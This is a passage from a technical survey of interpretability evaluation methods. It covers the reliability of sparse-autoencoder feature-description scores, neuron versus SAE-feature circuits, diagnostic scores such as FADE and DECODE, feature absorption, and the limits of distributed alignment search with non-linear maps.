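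These percentages depend on which options the experiment includes, as well as on the parts themselves. Adding a useless third procedure that scores 0.20 with both representations would raise the share of the variance due to the choice of procedure from 26% to 96%, even though the original four scores stay the same. A share of variance is therefore meaningful only when the set of options is realistic.

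Telling an interaction from noise also takes several runs of each pairing. If repeated runs of the same pairing differ by 0.10, the pattern in the table could be due to chance.

### What makes description scores vary

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to apportion the variation in scores for SAE feature descriptions. They asked whether these scores reflect the SAE or the rest of the pipeline. They used two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They varied five things:

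- **Corpus:** the Pile, which was also the SAEs' training data, C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code.
- **Random draw:** five random selections of ten texts from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly.
- **Explainer model:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Paraphrase:** the original description or one of three rewordings.
- **SAE architecture:** BatchTopK, Matryoshka or a standard SAE.

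Gemini Flash scored the descriptions by simulation, detection, fuzzing and *purity*. For purity, it rated how clearly each text expressed the description, and the score was high if the texts that fit the description also activated the feature most.

Random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M. Architecture accounted for at most 11%, in detection scores on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 50%. The paper's appendix instead gives these three shares as 50%, 15% and 46%, but in both versions the pipeline choices together account for more variance than architecture for every score on both models. The appendix's five shares add up to about 100%, so they seem to leave out the differences between individual features.

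Van der Ben and colleagues measured those differences separately with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which compares how much scores differ between features with how much one feature's score changes when the pipeline changes:

```
ICC  =  variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)
```

If the variance is 0.03 between features and 0.01 within a feature, the ICC is 0.75, which the study counts as good. Below 0.5 counts as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when features differ no more than the noise would lead one to expect. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M and then Apertus-8B:

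| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Changing the texts reduced reliability more than changing the explainer or the wording for every score except fuzzing, which was unreliable throughout. One Pythia feature received almost the same description in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variables, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. The description can't have caused the range in simulation scores, so the texts used for scoring probably did. Similar descriptions from two runs therefore don't show that their scores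 will agree.

Low ICCs also mean the list of best features changes from run to run. To measure this, van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from each pair of runs. With 240 features, two random lists of ten would share 0.4 features on average. When only the draw changed, the top ten by simulation overlapped about as much as random lists on both models. When only the wording changed, they overlapped 28 times as much on Pythia-160M and 44 times as much on Apertus-8B. Someone who uses one draw and simulation scores to pick the ten best-described features for closer study is therefore picking almost at random.

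### How far these results support the conclusion

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that researchers who used only one corpus and one draw cannot reliably attribute a difference in scores to the SAE. This conclusion is sensible, but the variance shares are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

The effect of the draw looks too systematic to be ordinary sampling noise. If the ten texts were drawn independently for each feature, the average over 150 or more features should hardly change from draw to draw. Instead, the average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from −0.12 to 0.52, and the five draws ranked in exactly the same order on Apertus-8B. Something must have affected most features in a draw together, possibly a shared random seed that picked, say, the 3rd and 17th strongest texts for every feature. A common shift increases the draw's share of the variance and lowers the ICC, but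 it would largely cancel out when comparing two SAEs on the same draw. It would not explain the unstable top-ten lists, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

When comparing SAEs, we need to know whether a different draw would change which one scores best. Such a change would be an interaction between the SAE and the draw, but the statistical model behind the variance shares has no interaction term, and the study compared architectures with every other choice held fixed. The study therefore shows that scores from papers with different pipelines are hard to compare, but not that another draw would change the result of a comparison within one pipeline.

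The share for architecture is also small partly because the study included only three SAEs per model, all trained for the same purpose on one layer. Adding an SAE with a random encoder, like the one Korznikov and colleagues tested, would probably have raised the share, as procedure 3 did in the invented example. Even among these three, the differences were not always negligible. On Apertus-8B, the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.70 on detection and the other two averaged 0.62, a gap of more than half a standard deviation, although van der Ben and colleagues describe all the gaps on this model as small. The same SAE had the lowest average on simulation, so which architecture looks best depends on the score.

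Some of the variation between corpora is probably real. A feature for assembly language may have a clear meaning in computer code and none on Wikipedia, and a good score should reflect that. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the top ten by simulation also did not agree between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. Changing the corpus or the draw changes both the texts that the explainer sees and the texts used for scoring. Testing one description on several sets of texts, and several descriptions on one set, would separate the effects of these two changes.

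A reliable score need not be valid, as van der Ben and colleagues stress. This kind of study does not detect flaws that add no variance, such as the cues behind Chen's explanation-free rules.

For future work, van der Ben and colleagues recommend a stability check before anyone interprets a difference between SAEs. The researcher repeats the evaluation with one factor changed, preferably the random draw because it is the cheapest to repeat. The scores fail the check if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as chance would produce. They also ask every paper to report:

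- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating texts and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer model
- at least one measure of stability

The scorer model should also be on this list, because Paulo and colleagues found that weaker scorers give lower scores. It may be missing because the study never varied it.

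### Neurons and SAE features as units of circuits

In one real case from research on circuits, the better units depended on the procedure. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) searched for the parts of Pythia-70M that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They ran the search twice, once with SAE features as the units and once with neurons. Both times, they estimated each unit's effect with integrated gradients, kept the units with the largest effects, and set everything else to its average value.

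SAE circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to recover half. Removing a few SAE nodes was enough to eliminate the model's ability to do the task, compared with hundreds of neurons. People also rated the SAE features as significantly easier to interpret than the neurons.

However, the node counts favor the SAE, because whatever it fails to reconstruct at a given point in the network counts as a single "error node", even though that error is a whole vector and a neuron is only one number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and they repeated the test without error nodes. Leaving out the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. Small circuits can also miss much of the model's behavior. The one they examined in detail, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers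 like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenged the result in 2026 by changing both the units and the procedure. An MLP block computes a long list of hidden values, passes each through a nonlinear function, and then mixes them into a shorter output vector. Marks and colleagues had used the entries of output vectors as their neurons. The 2026 study used the hidden values before mixing, which is closer to the usual meaning of "neuron". The nonlinear function acts on each hidden value separately, which favors keeping different information in different values, and mixing destroys that separation. On the same grammar tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of hidden values were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries.

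With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. The study then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which simplifies the network when computing slopes. RelP treats attention weights, normalisation factors and part of the MLP's nonlinear function as constants, and it halves the slope wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. For example, if y = x · x and x = 3, the slope is 6 and slope times input is 18, which is twice the output. Halving the slope to 3 gives the correct total of 9. The study used the simplified network only to rank the units and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

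With RelP, about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated almost all of the model's performance on the task. RelP helped SAE features much less, with a slight improvement for SAEs trained on MLP outputs and none for SAEs trained on the residual stream. As in the invented example, the representation and the attribution method interact. SAE features have an advantage with integrated gradients but not with RelP, so an experiment that used only integrated gradients would have credited SAE features with a gain that is partly due to a weak attribution method.

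The comparison doesn't separate the choice of location from the choice between neurons and SAE features, because the SAEs were trained on the outputs of network components and not on the hidden values. It also left out ordinary attribution patching. On the MIB benchmark, where the units are much larger components, RelP and attribution patching both had an average circuit-model distance of 0.08 on Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.16 for the version of integrated gradients used in the grammar experiment. A simpler method may therefore achieve part of RelP's gain.

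Further tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B found that hidden values give far smaller circuits than output entries. With integrated gradients, hidden values came close to SAE features, and a wider SAE made little difference. This fits MIB's results for named variables, where SAE features did no better than plain neurons.

Circuits are also hard to compare by their number of nodes because the searches start from different numbers of candidate nodes. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Gemma 2 2B has 239,616 MLP neurons. With SAE features and paired inputs, only the features that differ between the two inputs can receive a score, which leaves about 10,700 to 31,100 candidates per example. Reports of a circuit's size should therefore include the number of candidates.

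A small, faithful circuit may still be hard to understand. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) favors SAE features because they give cleaner circuits that people find easier to interpret, though it notes that searching through so many features can take too much computation. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the neuron study found 257 neurons with large effects, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and turning five of the six up or down changed the model's answer. But according to the study, a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The ratings that Marks and colleagues collected don't show whether SAE features are easier to interpret than these neurons, because the raters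 compared SAE features with output entries, not with the hidden values that made the neuron circuits small.

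## Tracing a bad explanation to the part at fault

Variance shares and crossed experiments describe many explanations at once. Someone with one bad explanation needs to know whether to change the unit, the description or the test that gave the low score. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives each description four scores instead of one, because different faults lower different scores.

### Four scores for one description

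A language model, usually GPT-4o mini in these experiments, writes and rates the test texts:

| Score | How FADE computes it |
|---|---|
| Clarity | The language model writes texts from the description. FADE compares the feature's activation on them with its activation on ordinary texts. |
| Responsiveness | The language model rates whether each of 500 ordinary texts fits the description. FADE compares activation on those that fit and those that don't. |
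| Purity | Using the same ratings, FADE measures how far the strongest activations are limited to texts that fit. |
| Faithfulness | FADE turns the feature up and down while the model under study continues some texts, and measures how often the described concept appears. |

Let P be the chance that a text with the concept activates the feature more than a text without it. Let R₀ be the share of continuations that show the concept when the feature is off, and R the highest share at any setting. Then

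```
clarity and responsiveness  =  | 2P − 1 |
faithfulness                =  (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀),  or 0 if R is below R₀
```

Purity is the average precision when the texts are ranked by activation. Each fitting text has a precision, which is the share of fitting texts among all texts ranked at least as high, and purity is the mean of these precisions.

Responsiveness and purity use the same ratings but can differ widely. Suppose 10 of the 500 texts fit the description, but the feature fires most strongly on 10 unrelated texts, then on the 10 that fit, and least on the other 480. Each fitting text outranks 480 of the 490 that don't fit, so P is 0.98 and responsiveness is 0.96. Precision rises from 1/11 at the first fitting text, in 11th place, to 10/20 at the last, in 20th place, so purity is only 0.33. High responsiveness with low purity means that the feature responds to the described concept,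 but responds at least as strongly to something else.

### What the combinations point to

Puri and colleagues illustrate the main patterns with four features:

| What the feature responds to | Fault | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Having something "under someone's belt" | The description, "belt", misses the idiom | Clarity |
| "Each", but also many unrelated common words | The feature is not specific | Clarity and purity |
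| A main concept, which the description names, and others | The feature has several meanings | Purity |
| Something narrower than its description | The description is too broad | Responsiveness and purity |

The first and last descriptions are both too broad, yet they lower different scores, probably because one describes a more common concept than the other. A language model asked for texts about belts will write about trousers and conveyor belts, which don't activate the feature, so clarity is low. But few ordinary texts mention belts, and the 500 rated texts include the 50 that activate the feature most, so most of the rated texts that mention belts will contain the idiom. A description that fits many ordinary texts will fit many rated texts that don't activate the feature.

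Low purity, like a low detection score, can come from a mixed feature or from a description that is too narrow. For one feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a description about names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna" scored 0.77 on simulation and did well on clarity and responsiveness, but its purity was close to zero. Another description of the same feature, about the word "is", had higher purity but lower clarity and responsiveness. The feature responds to both, and to some patterns in computer code, so it is mainly the feature that is at fault. FADE's scores don't distinguish the two faults, because Puri and colleagues accept any description that covers everything the feature responds to, even if those things are unrelated. The feature that mixed tax law and knitting could therefore get full marks.

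A low clarity score can also reflect a fault in either the description or the feature. An SAE feature described as the token "self" in object-oriented code scored 0.93 on responsiveness and 0.81 on purity, but low on clarity, and it did not activate on some instances of "self". Puri and colleagues attribute this to an imprecise description, but a feature that arbitrarily missed some instances would produce the same scores. The sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues, which uses no description, distinguishes the two cases.

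Sometimes the fault lies in the examples given to the explainer, rather than in the feature or the explainer itself. One SAE feature fires on new lines, but Puri and colleagues had split their texts into sentences, which removed the line breaks. The explainer model received only irrelevant examples and described the feature as mathematical expressions and numerical values. Neuronpedia had suitable examples, but its description, "function definitions in a programming context", was also wrong.

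A description can also score well without identifying its feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 human-labelled features and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 features across 18 layers. Some of these may do the same job in different layers, but when two features in the same layer share a label, it leaves out whatever distinguishes them.

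### Neurons, SAE features and explainer models

Puri and colleagues also scored about 1,000 randomly chosen units from each of several sets in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. For the SAEs, they compared their own descriptions with those on Neuronpedia:

| Units | Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Their own | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
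| SAE, 16,000 features | Their own | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Their own | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

SAE features had higher purity than neurons, as expected if they have fewer meanings, but lower clarity. Puri and colleagues explain that many SAE features respond to one word in one setting, so a slightly inaccurate description produces texts that don't activate the feature. The gap in faithfulness is harder to interpret because the experiment changed the two kinds of activation differently. It multiplied a neuron's current activation, which has little effect when that activation is close to zero, but for SAE features it used multiples of the highest activation seen in the data.

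The last four rows compare two SAEs, each with two sets of descriptions. The new descriptions raised clarity by 0.14 for the smaller SAE and by 0.17 for the larger one, so much of Neuronpedia's low clarity came from its descriptions. The larger SAE lowered clarity by 0.11 with the new descriptions and by 0.14 with Neuronpedia's. The interaction is only 0.03, so the SAE and the descriptions affected clarity almost independently here. The new descriptions had some advantage, however, because Puri and colleagues had used FADE to refine their prompts and took both the example texts and the test texts from the Pile.

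Changing the explainer model or its prompt had these effects on descriptions of SAE features:

| Change | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer: Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 to 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.66 |
| Explainer: Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o | 0.50 to 0.61 | 0.66 to 0.73 |
| Worked examples in the prompt: none to 20 | 0.53 to 0.61 | 0.70 to 0.73 |
| Activating texts: 5 to 50 | 0.56 to 0.60 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
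| Activations as numbers instead of brackets around words | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.69 to 0.72 |

The smallest model often failed to follow the required format, which partly explains its low scores. Otherwise, no single change raised clarity by more than about 0.1. If a description still scores low with a stronger explainer and more examples, the feature is more likely to be at fault than the explainer.

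Of these changes, only the choice of a very small explainer clearly affected faithfulness. Evidence about the feature's effects did raise it, as in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test. Lists of the words that a feature promotes scored 0.29 on faithfulness and 0.38 on clarity, while descriptions written from activating texts scored 0.21 and 0.57. Low faithfulness alone may therefore mean only that the description covers the feature's inputs and leaves out its effects.

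### Features with gaps

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used spelling, where the right answer is known, to study gaps in features. One SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B fired on words that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. Setting the "short" feature to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. The effect disappeared when they first removed the part of the feature's direction that pointed towards "starts with S". The "short" feature had therefore absorbed the S feature's role for this word. Rewriting the S feature's description could at best add a list of exceptions.

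*Feature splitting*, in which several features share one concept, is not always a fault. For example, one SAE sensibly had separate features for words starting with a small l and a capital L. To find splits, Chanin and colleagues use sparse probing with one feature, then two, and so on. If adding a feature raises the F1 score by over 0.03, they count it as part of the split. They then look for absorption in words that a classifier on the raw activations labels correctly but that activate none of these features. They count a case only if one other feature has by far the largest effect on the spelling and points partly in the classifier's direction. This misses cases where the absorption is spread over several features, so it probably underestimates absorption. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs with more features or fewer active at once.

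The lasting remedy is to retrain the SAE with a different penalty. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, take each feature's activations over a whole batch of texts, square them, add them up and take the root. They add these totals for pairs of features with similar directions. Suppose a batch has four words that start with S, one of them "short", and each concept has strength 1:

| Features | Usual penalty (sum of activations) | Penalty across the batch |
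|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" on all four words, "short" on one | 4 + 1 = 5 | √4 + √1 = 3 |
| "Starts with S" on three words, a merged feature on "short" | 3 + 1.41 = 4.41 | √3 + √2 = 3.15 |

Unlike the usual penalty, the new one favours the clean features. The full method also weights each pair by the similarity of its directions, so it doesn't affect unrelated features. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, it reduced splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activations independently, reduced both further but reconstructed less well.

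Gaps can also come from the limit on active features in a TopK SAE. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked whether the same features still fired. In GPT-2, features that fire on 0.5% to 5% of tokens stayed on after paraphrasing 65% of the time when the SAE kept 32 features per token, but only 50% when it kept 128, even though reconstruction improved. Features just above the cut-off dropped out in 94% of cases, and those far above it in under 1%. A new training objective that keeps active features ranked above competing ones raised the rate at which features stayed on by 8.8 percentage points. Keeping fewer features is not a general remedy, because Tian and colleagues found higher average sensitivity in SAEs with more active features.

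### Sorting features by cause

FADE users have to work out the cause from the scores. With DECODE, a tool by Kim and colleagues, people assign the cause for some features, and the tool extends their decisions to the rest. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write a description for each feature. Each description gets a fuzzing score, a detection score and an embedding score. The embedding score measures whether the description's vector is closer to the vectors of texts that activate the feature than to those of texts that don't.

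DECODE also measures agreement among the explainers. It splits the descriptions into phrases and groups those with similar meanings. Each explainer's phrases share a total weight of 1, and

```
consensus  =  ⅓ · Σ over groups  [ (explainers in the group − 1) / 2 ] · weight of the group
```

Suppose three explainers each write two phrases. All three mention missing things, two also mention law, and the third mentions dates. The phrases about missing things contribute 1 × 1.5, those about law contribute ½ × 1, and the one about dates contributes nothing. The total is 2, which is divided by 3 to give a consensus of 2/3.

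The user then works through three stages:

1. Compare pairs of features with similar directions, and remove pairs that divide a concept arbitrarily.
2. Read each remaining feature's activating texts and decide whether the descriptions match them.
3. For the descriptions that don't match, decide what went wrong.

In the first stage, one expert found a feature for words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another for "state" alone. Each feature had an accurate description, and the expert could see that the boundary between them was arbitrary only by comparing the two.

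At every stage, a classifier learns from the user's labels and labels the remaining features. In the case study, three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The last three columns give the share of features that each expert's session put in each category:

| Label | Meaning | Part at fault | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
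| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide a concept arbitrarily | SAE | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Well explained | The descriptions match the texts | None | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending | Explainer | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainer | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
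| Noisy activation | The texts have no coherent pattern | SAE | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE, so retraining it would help more than improving the explainer's prompts. All three sessions support this, but over 99% of the labels came from the classifiers. To check the labels, one author and a language model labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. The experts' own labels had an average F1 across categories of 0.60 to 0.65 against this reference, while the classifiers' labels had only 0.23 to 0.29. Combining all three experts gave 0.62, but every feature in the reference set then had a label from a person, so this result doesn't show how accurate the labels are for the other 16,151 features.

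The label "noisy activation" also covers more than noise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features with several meanings, or features best described by their effect on the output, may need their own category. The feature that promotes words about reputation would probably count as noisy, which would wrongly attribute the fault to the SAE even though the feature is useful. The share for incoherent splitting is probably too low, because by default DECODE compares only features whose directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. The "short" feature had a similarity of only 0.12 to the direction for "starts with S", so this screen would probably miss such absorption.

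### When the explainers share a blind spot

Nobody has the correct description of a learned feature, so DECODE uses agreement among explainers as a stand-in. This works only if the explainers make different mistakes. If all three wrote "words that start with S", consensus would be 1 despite the gap at "short". *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they give the same wrong answer much more often than chance, and that more accurate models agree more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905. Describing a feature is more open-ended than choosing an answer, so these rates may not carry over, but using stronger explainers doesn't guarantee that their mistakes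 will be independent.

Kim and colleagues add the three scores and a human reader as further checks, but Llama scores all the descriptions, including its own, and the experts paid little attention to the scores. The human reader isn't fully independent either. One expert read the shared phrase "missing" before the texts, found few matches and rejected the descriptions. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The two experts who read the texts first did not reverse any decisions in this way. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the evidence before the shared phrase.

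### An order of checks

For a learned feature with a bad description, it makes sense to test the score first, then the feature, and only then the description:

1. Repeat the scoring with new texts, and with another feature's description as a control. If the score changes a lot with the new texts, or stays high with the wrong description, repair the test first.
2. Read activating texts from the whole activation range without looking at the description. If they have nothing in common, turn the feature up and look for a consistent effect on the output before blaming the SAE.
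3. Have a language model write similar texts from the examples alone. If the feature often stays off, find out which features fire instead.
4. If the feature passes these checks, rewrite the description with a stronger explainer or more varied examples, and score both versions on the same texts.

A surrogate explainer can be tested in a similar order. The first step is to check that removing units changes the model's output. The second is to check how well the surrogate fits and whether its weights stay the same across repeated runs. The last is to change the units while keeping the sampling and the surrogate fixed.

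| Symptom | Likely culprit | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description score changes with new texts | Too few test texts, or unrepresentative ones | Score the same description on several draws | Average over draws |
| Clarity low, responsiveness and purity high | Description too broad, or feature with gaps | Sensitivity test without a description | Narrow the description if the feature fires; otherwise look for absorption |
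| Purity low, responsiveness high | Feature with several meanings, or description too narrow | Read the strongest texts that don't fit | Broaden the description if the subject is the same; otherwise try another SAE |
| Feature skips some clear cases | Absorption | Zero the feature that fires instead and watch the output | Use the features as a group, or retrain with a different penalty |
| Feature drops out under paraphrase | TopK cut-off | Measure how far its activation is above the cut-off | Retrain to keep its rank stable |
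| Activating texts have nothing in common | Noisy feature, or one defined by its effect | Turn the feature up | Describe the effect, or discard the feature |
| One description fits many features | Explainer too general | Score it on texts that activate similar features | Show the explainer those texts as contrasts |
| Surrogate weights all near zero | Removal rule hides too little | Remove every unit and compare outputs | Change the filling |
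| Surrogate fits poorly | Surrogate too simple, or region too wide | Fit a more flexible model to the same samples | Change the surrogate or shrink the region |
| Surrogate weights differ between runs | Too few samples for the number of units | Repeat with several times as many samples | Add samples or merge units |
| Weight of a binned number changes sign with the sample | Bin compared with a mixture of high and low values | Compare outputs above and below the bin separately | Split where the model's output changes |
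| Surrogate fits well but misses a known cause | Segment boundaries | Redraw the segments and keep everything else fixed | Use units that isolate the cause |

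## Where the separation breaks down

The checks for tracing a fault assume someone can test one part of a pipeline without the others. In some pipelines this is only partly true. The units may already contain part of the explanation, they may make sense to one reader but not to another, or people may recognise them but not be able to describe them. One recent method has no separate units.

### Features fitted to a hypothesis

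A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features before anyone has asked a question about the model, whereas distributed alignment search (DAS) trains its features to fit an algorithm that the researcher has guessed. A high DAS score may mean that the network has the algorithm's variable, or that the training found some other way to produce the predicted answers.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far that second possibility can go. Their theorem is about the *alignment map*, the reversible function that turns a layer's hidden state into new variables, some of which should match the algorithm's. Ordinary DAS allows only linear maps, which in effect rotate the axes. Sutter and colleagues allow any reversible map and assume that:

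1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, *any* algorithm that solves the task matches the network perfectly under interchange interventions.

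The earlier carry example shows why. Suppose a network has memorised every sum and never computes a carry. Swapping the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should still give 32, and an unrestricted map can guarantee that answer:

```
hidden state for 17 + 25                   →  (carry 1, the rest of 17 + 25)
(carry 0, the rest of 17 + 25)             →  any unused hidden state that leads to "32"
```

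By the second condition, the input 17 + 25 can be identified from the hidden state, so the map can label that state with a carry of 1. No real input has the combination in the second line, so the map can assign that combination to any unused state. The third condition guarantees that a state leading to 32 exists, so the swap succeeds even though the arithmetic is in the map rather than the network.

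The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues trained maps for a small three-layer network that decides whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. With linear maps, the variable for "this pair matches" was much harder to find in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network represents it. With a flexible map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared. The flexible map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

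The next experiments used Pythia language models, which had to complete a sentence with the right name. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. Flexible maps scored 100% even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not predict this result, because it covers only networks that can do the task. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

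Two of Sutter and colleagues' results show limits to this problem. On the matching task, an algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with every map, which they attribute to the maps being too small. The flexible map for the language models also failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, so its perfect scores depended on familiar names.

One reply is to restrict the map in advance. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defines a network as implementing an algorithm only relative to a stated class of maps. This helps only if there is a good reason to choose one class over another, and researchers disagree about that. Sutter and colleagues cite what they consider strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case of a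 non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, and its clearest example of one comes from small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols.

A restricted map can give a negative result. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of DAS limited to rotations to look for a carry in two versions of a model. On new problems, swapping the supposed carry produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. Scores were about as low on the problems used for tuning, so the search had not found a carry even there. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task.

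The other reply is to test on new inputs. The MIB benchmark's hidden test set for the name task contains names and objects that are missing from its public data. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map failed this kind of test. But in the shared task that Arad and colleagues report, the team with the non-linear versions of DAS did not enter the name task, so its methods have not been tested on the new names and objects.

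According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions is not enough to locate each of the algorithm's variables in the network. Locating them requires a further condition, which assigns each variable its own block of the network.

What a feature represents can also depend on which algorithm is used to explain the network. Suppose the matching network treats one pair of different objects as the same. The feature is wrong about that pair if the algorithm is "check whether the objects match", but right if the algorithm includes an exception for the pair. The second algorithm fits the network better, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests that the first may explain more, partly because it is simpler.

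The objection is decisive against unrestricted maps but manageable for restricted ones. A builder should choose the class of map beforehand, test on inputs with new content, and run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. A good result then supports the features and the hypothesis together. Testing another hypothesis requires new training, whereas SAE features can be reused across hypotheses. SAE features lose some of this advantage if a mask is trained to select the ones that fit a hypothesis, though selecting from a fixed list leaves much less freedom than an arbitrary map.

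### Interpretable to whom

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that units are interpretable only to a particular person. They define interpretability as the machine's ability to communicate with that person, which requires that a name mean the same thing to both. Their example is the word "intraepithelial", which may be essential when explaining a diagnosis to a doctor but meaningless to the patient.

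They describe the requirement as a game of transferring names. A person has a set of knobs, one for each concept they understand, such as an object's size or brightness. They turn a knob, watch the machine's units, and try to work out which unit deserves the concept's name. Suppose the size knob goes through 1, 2, 3 and 4:

| Unit | Reading as size goes from 1 to 4 | Does brightness also affect it? | Can the person name it? |
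|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30, 40 | No | Yes, "size" |
| B | 30, 10, 40, 20 | No | Hardly, because the readings follow no order |
| C | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Yes | No, because it mixes two concepts |

Only unit A is *aligned* with the person's concepts. In the simplest version of the definition, each unit must depend on a single human concept, and its average value must either always rise or always fall as that concept increases. Unit B meets the first condition, which researchers call disentanglement and often associate with interpretability, but it fails the second, so disentanglement alone is not enough for alignment. Several units may share a concept. For example, one unit could give temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, and a person could name both.

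A unit has *concept leakage* when it also encodes information beyond its own concept. In one example, a network learns to recognise the shape and size of a white figure from fully labelled pictures in which the figure is always in the centre. A classifier then has to tell whether the figure in other pictures is near the top right or the bottom left, using only the network's units for shape and size. If it does better than chance, those units contain information about position. Checking the units against the original labels would not reveal this.

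Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by how much the units help to predict a label that they should say nothing about:

```
leakage  =  best average log-likelihood with the units  −  best without them
```

If both positions are equally common, the best prediction without the units gives each a probability of ½, so its average log-likelihood is −0.69. Suppose a classifier using the units can give one position a probability of 0.8 and be right 80% of the time. Its average log-likelihood is 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50, so the leakage is 0.19. Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned units have no leakage. But a unit can have no leakage and still be as scrambled as unit B.

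Leakage can mislead people even if the explanation procedure works perfectly. If a unit named "red" also responds to some blue objects, a correct procedure may report that the model accepted a blue object because it was red. Researchers can detect the leak without running an explanation procedure, so they can still test the representation separately. But whether the leak counts as a fault depends on the unit's name. For example, a unit that responds to both shape and rough position would not be leaking if it were named "shape and rough position".

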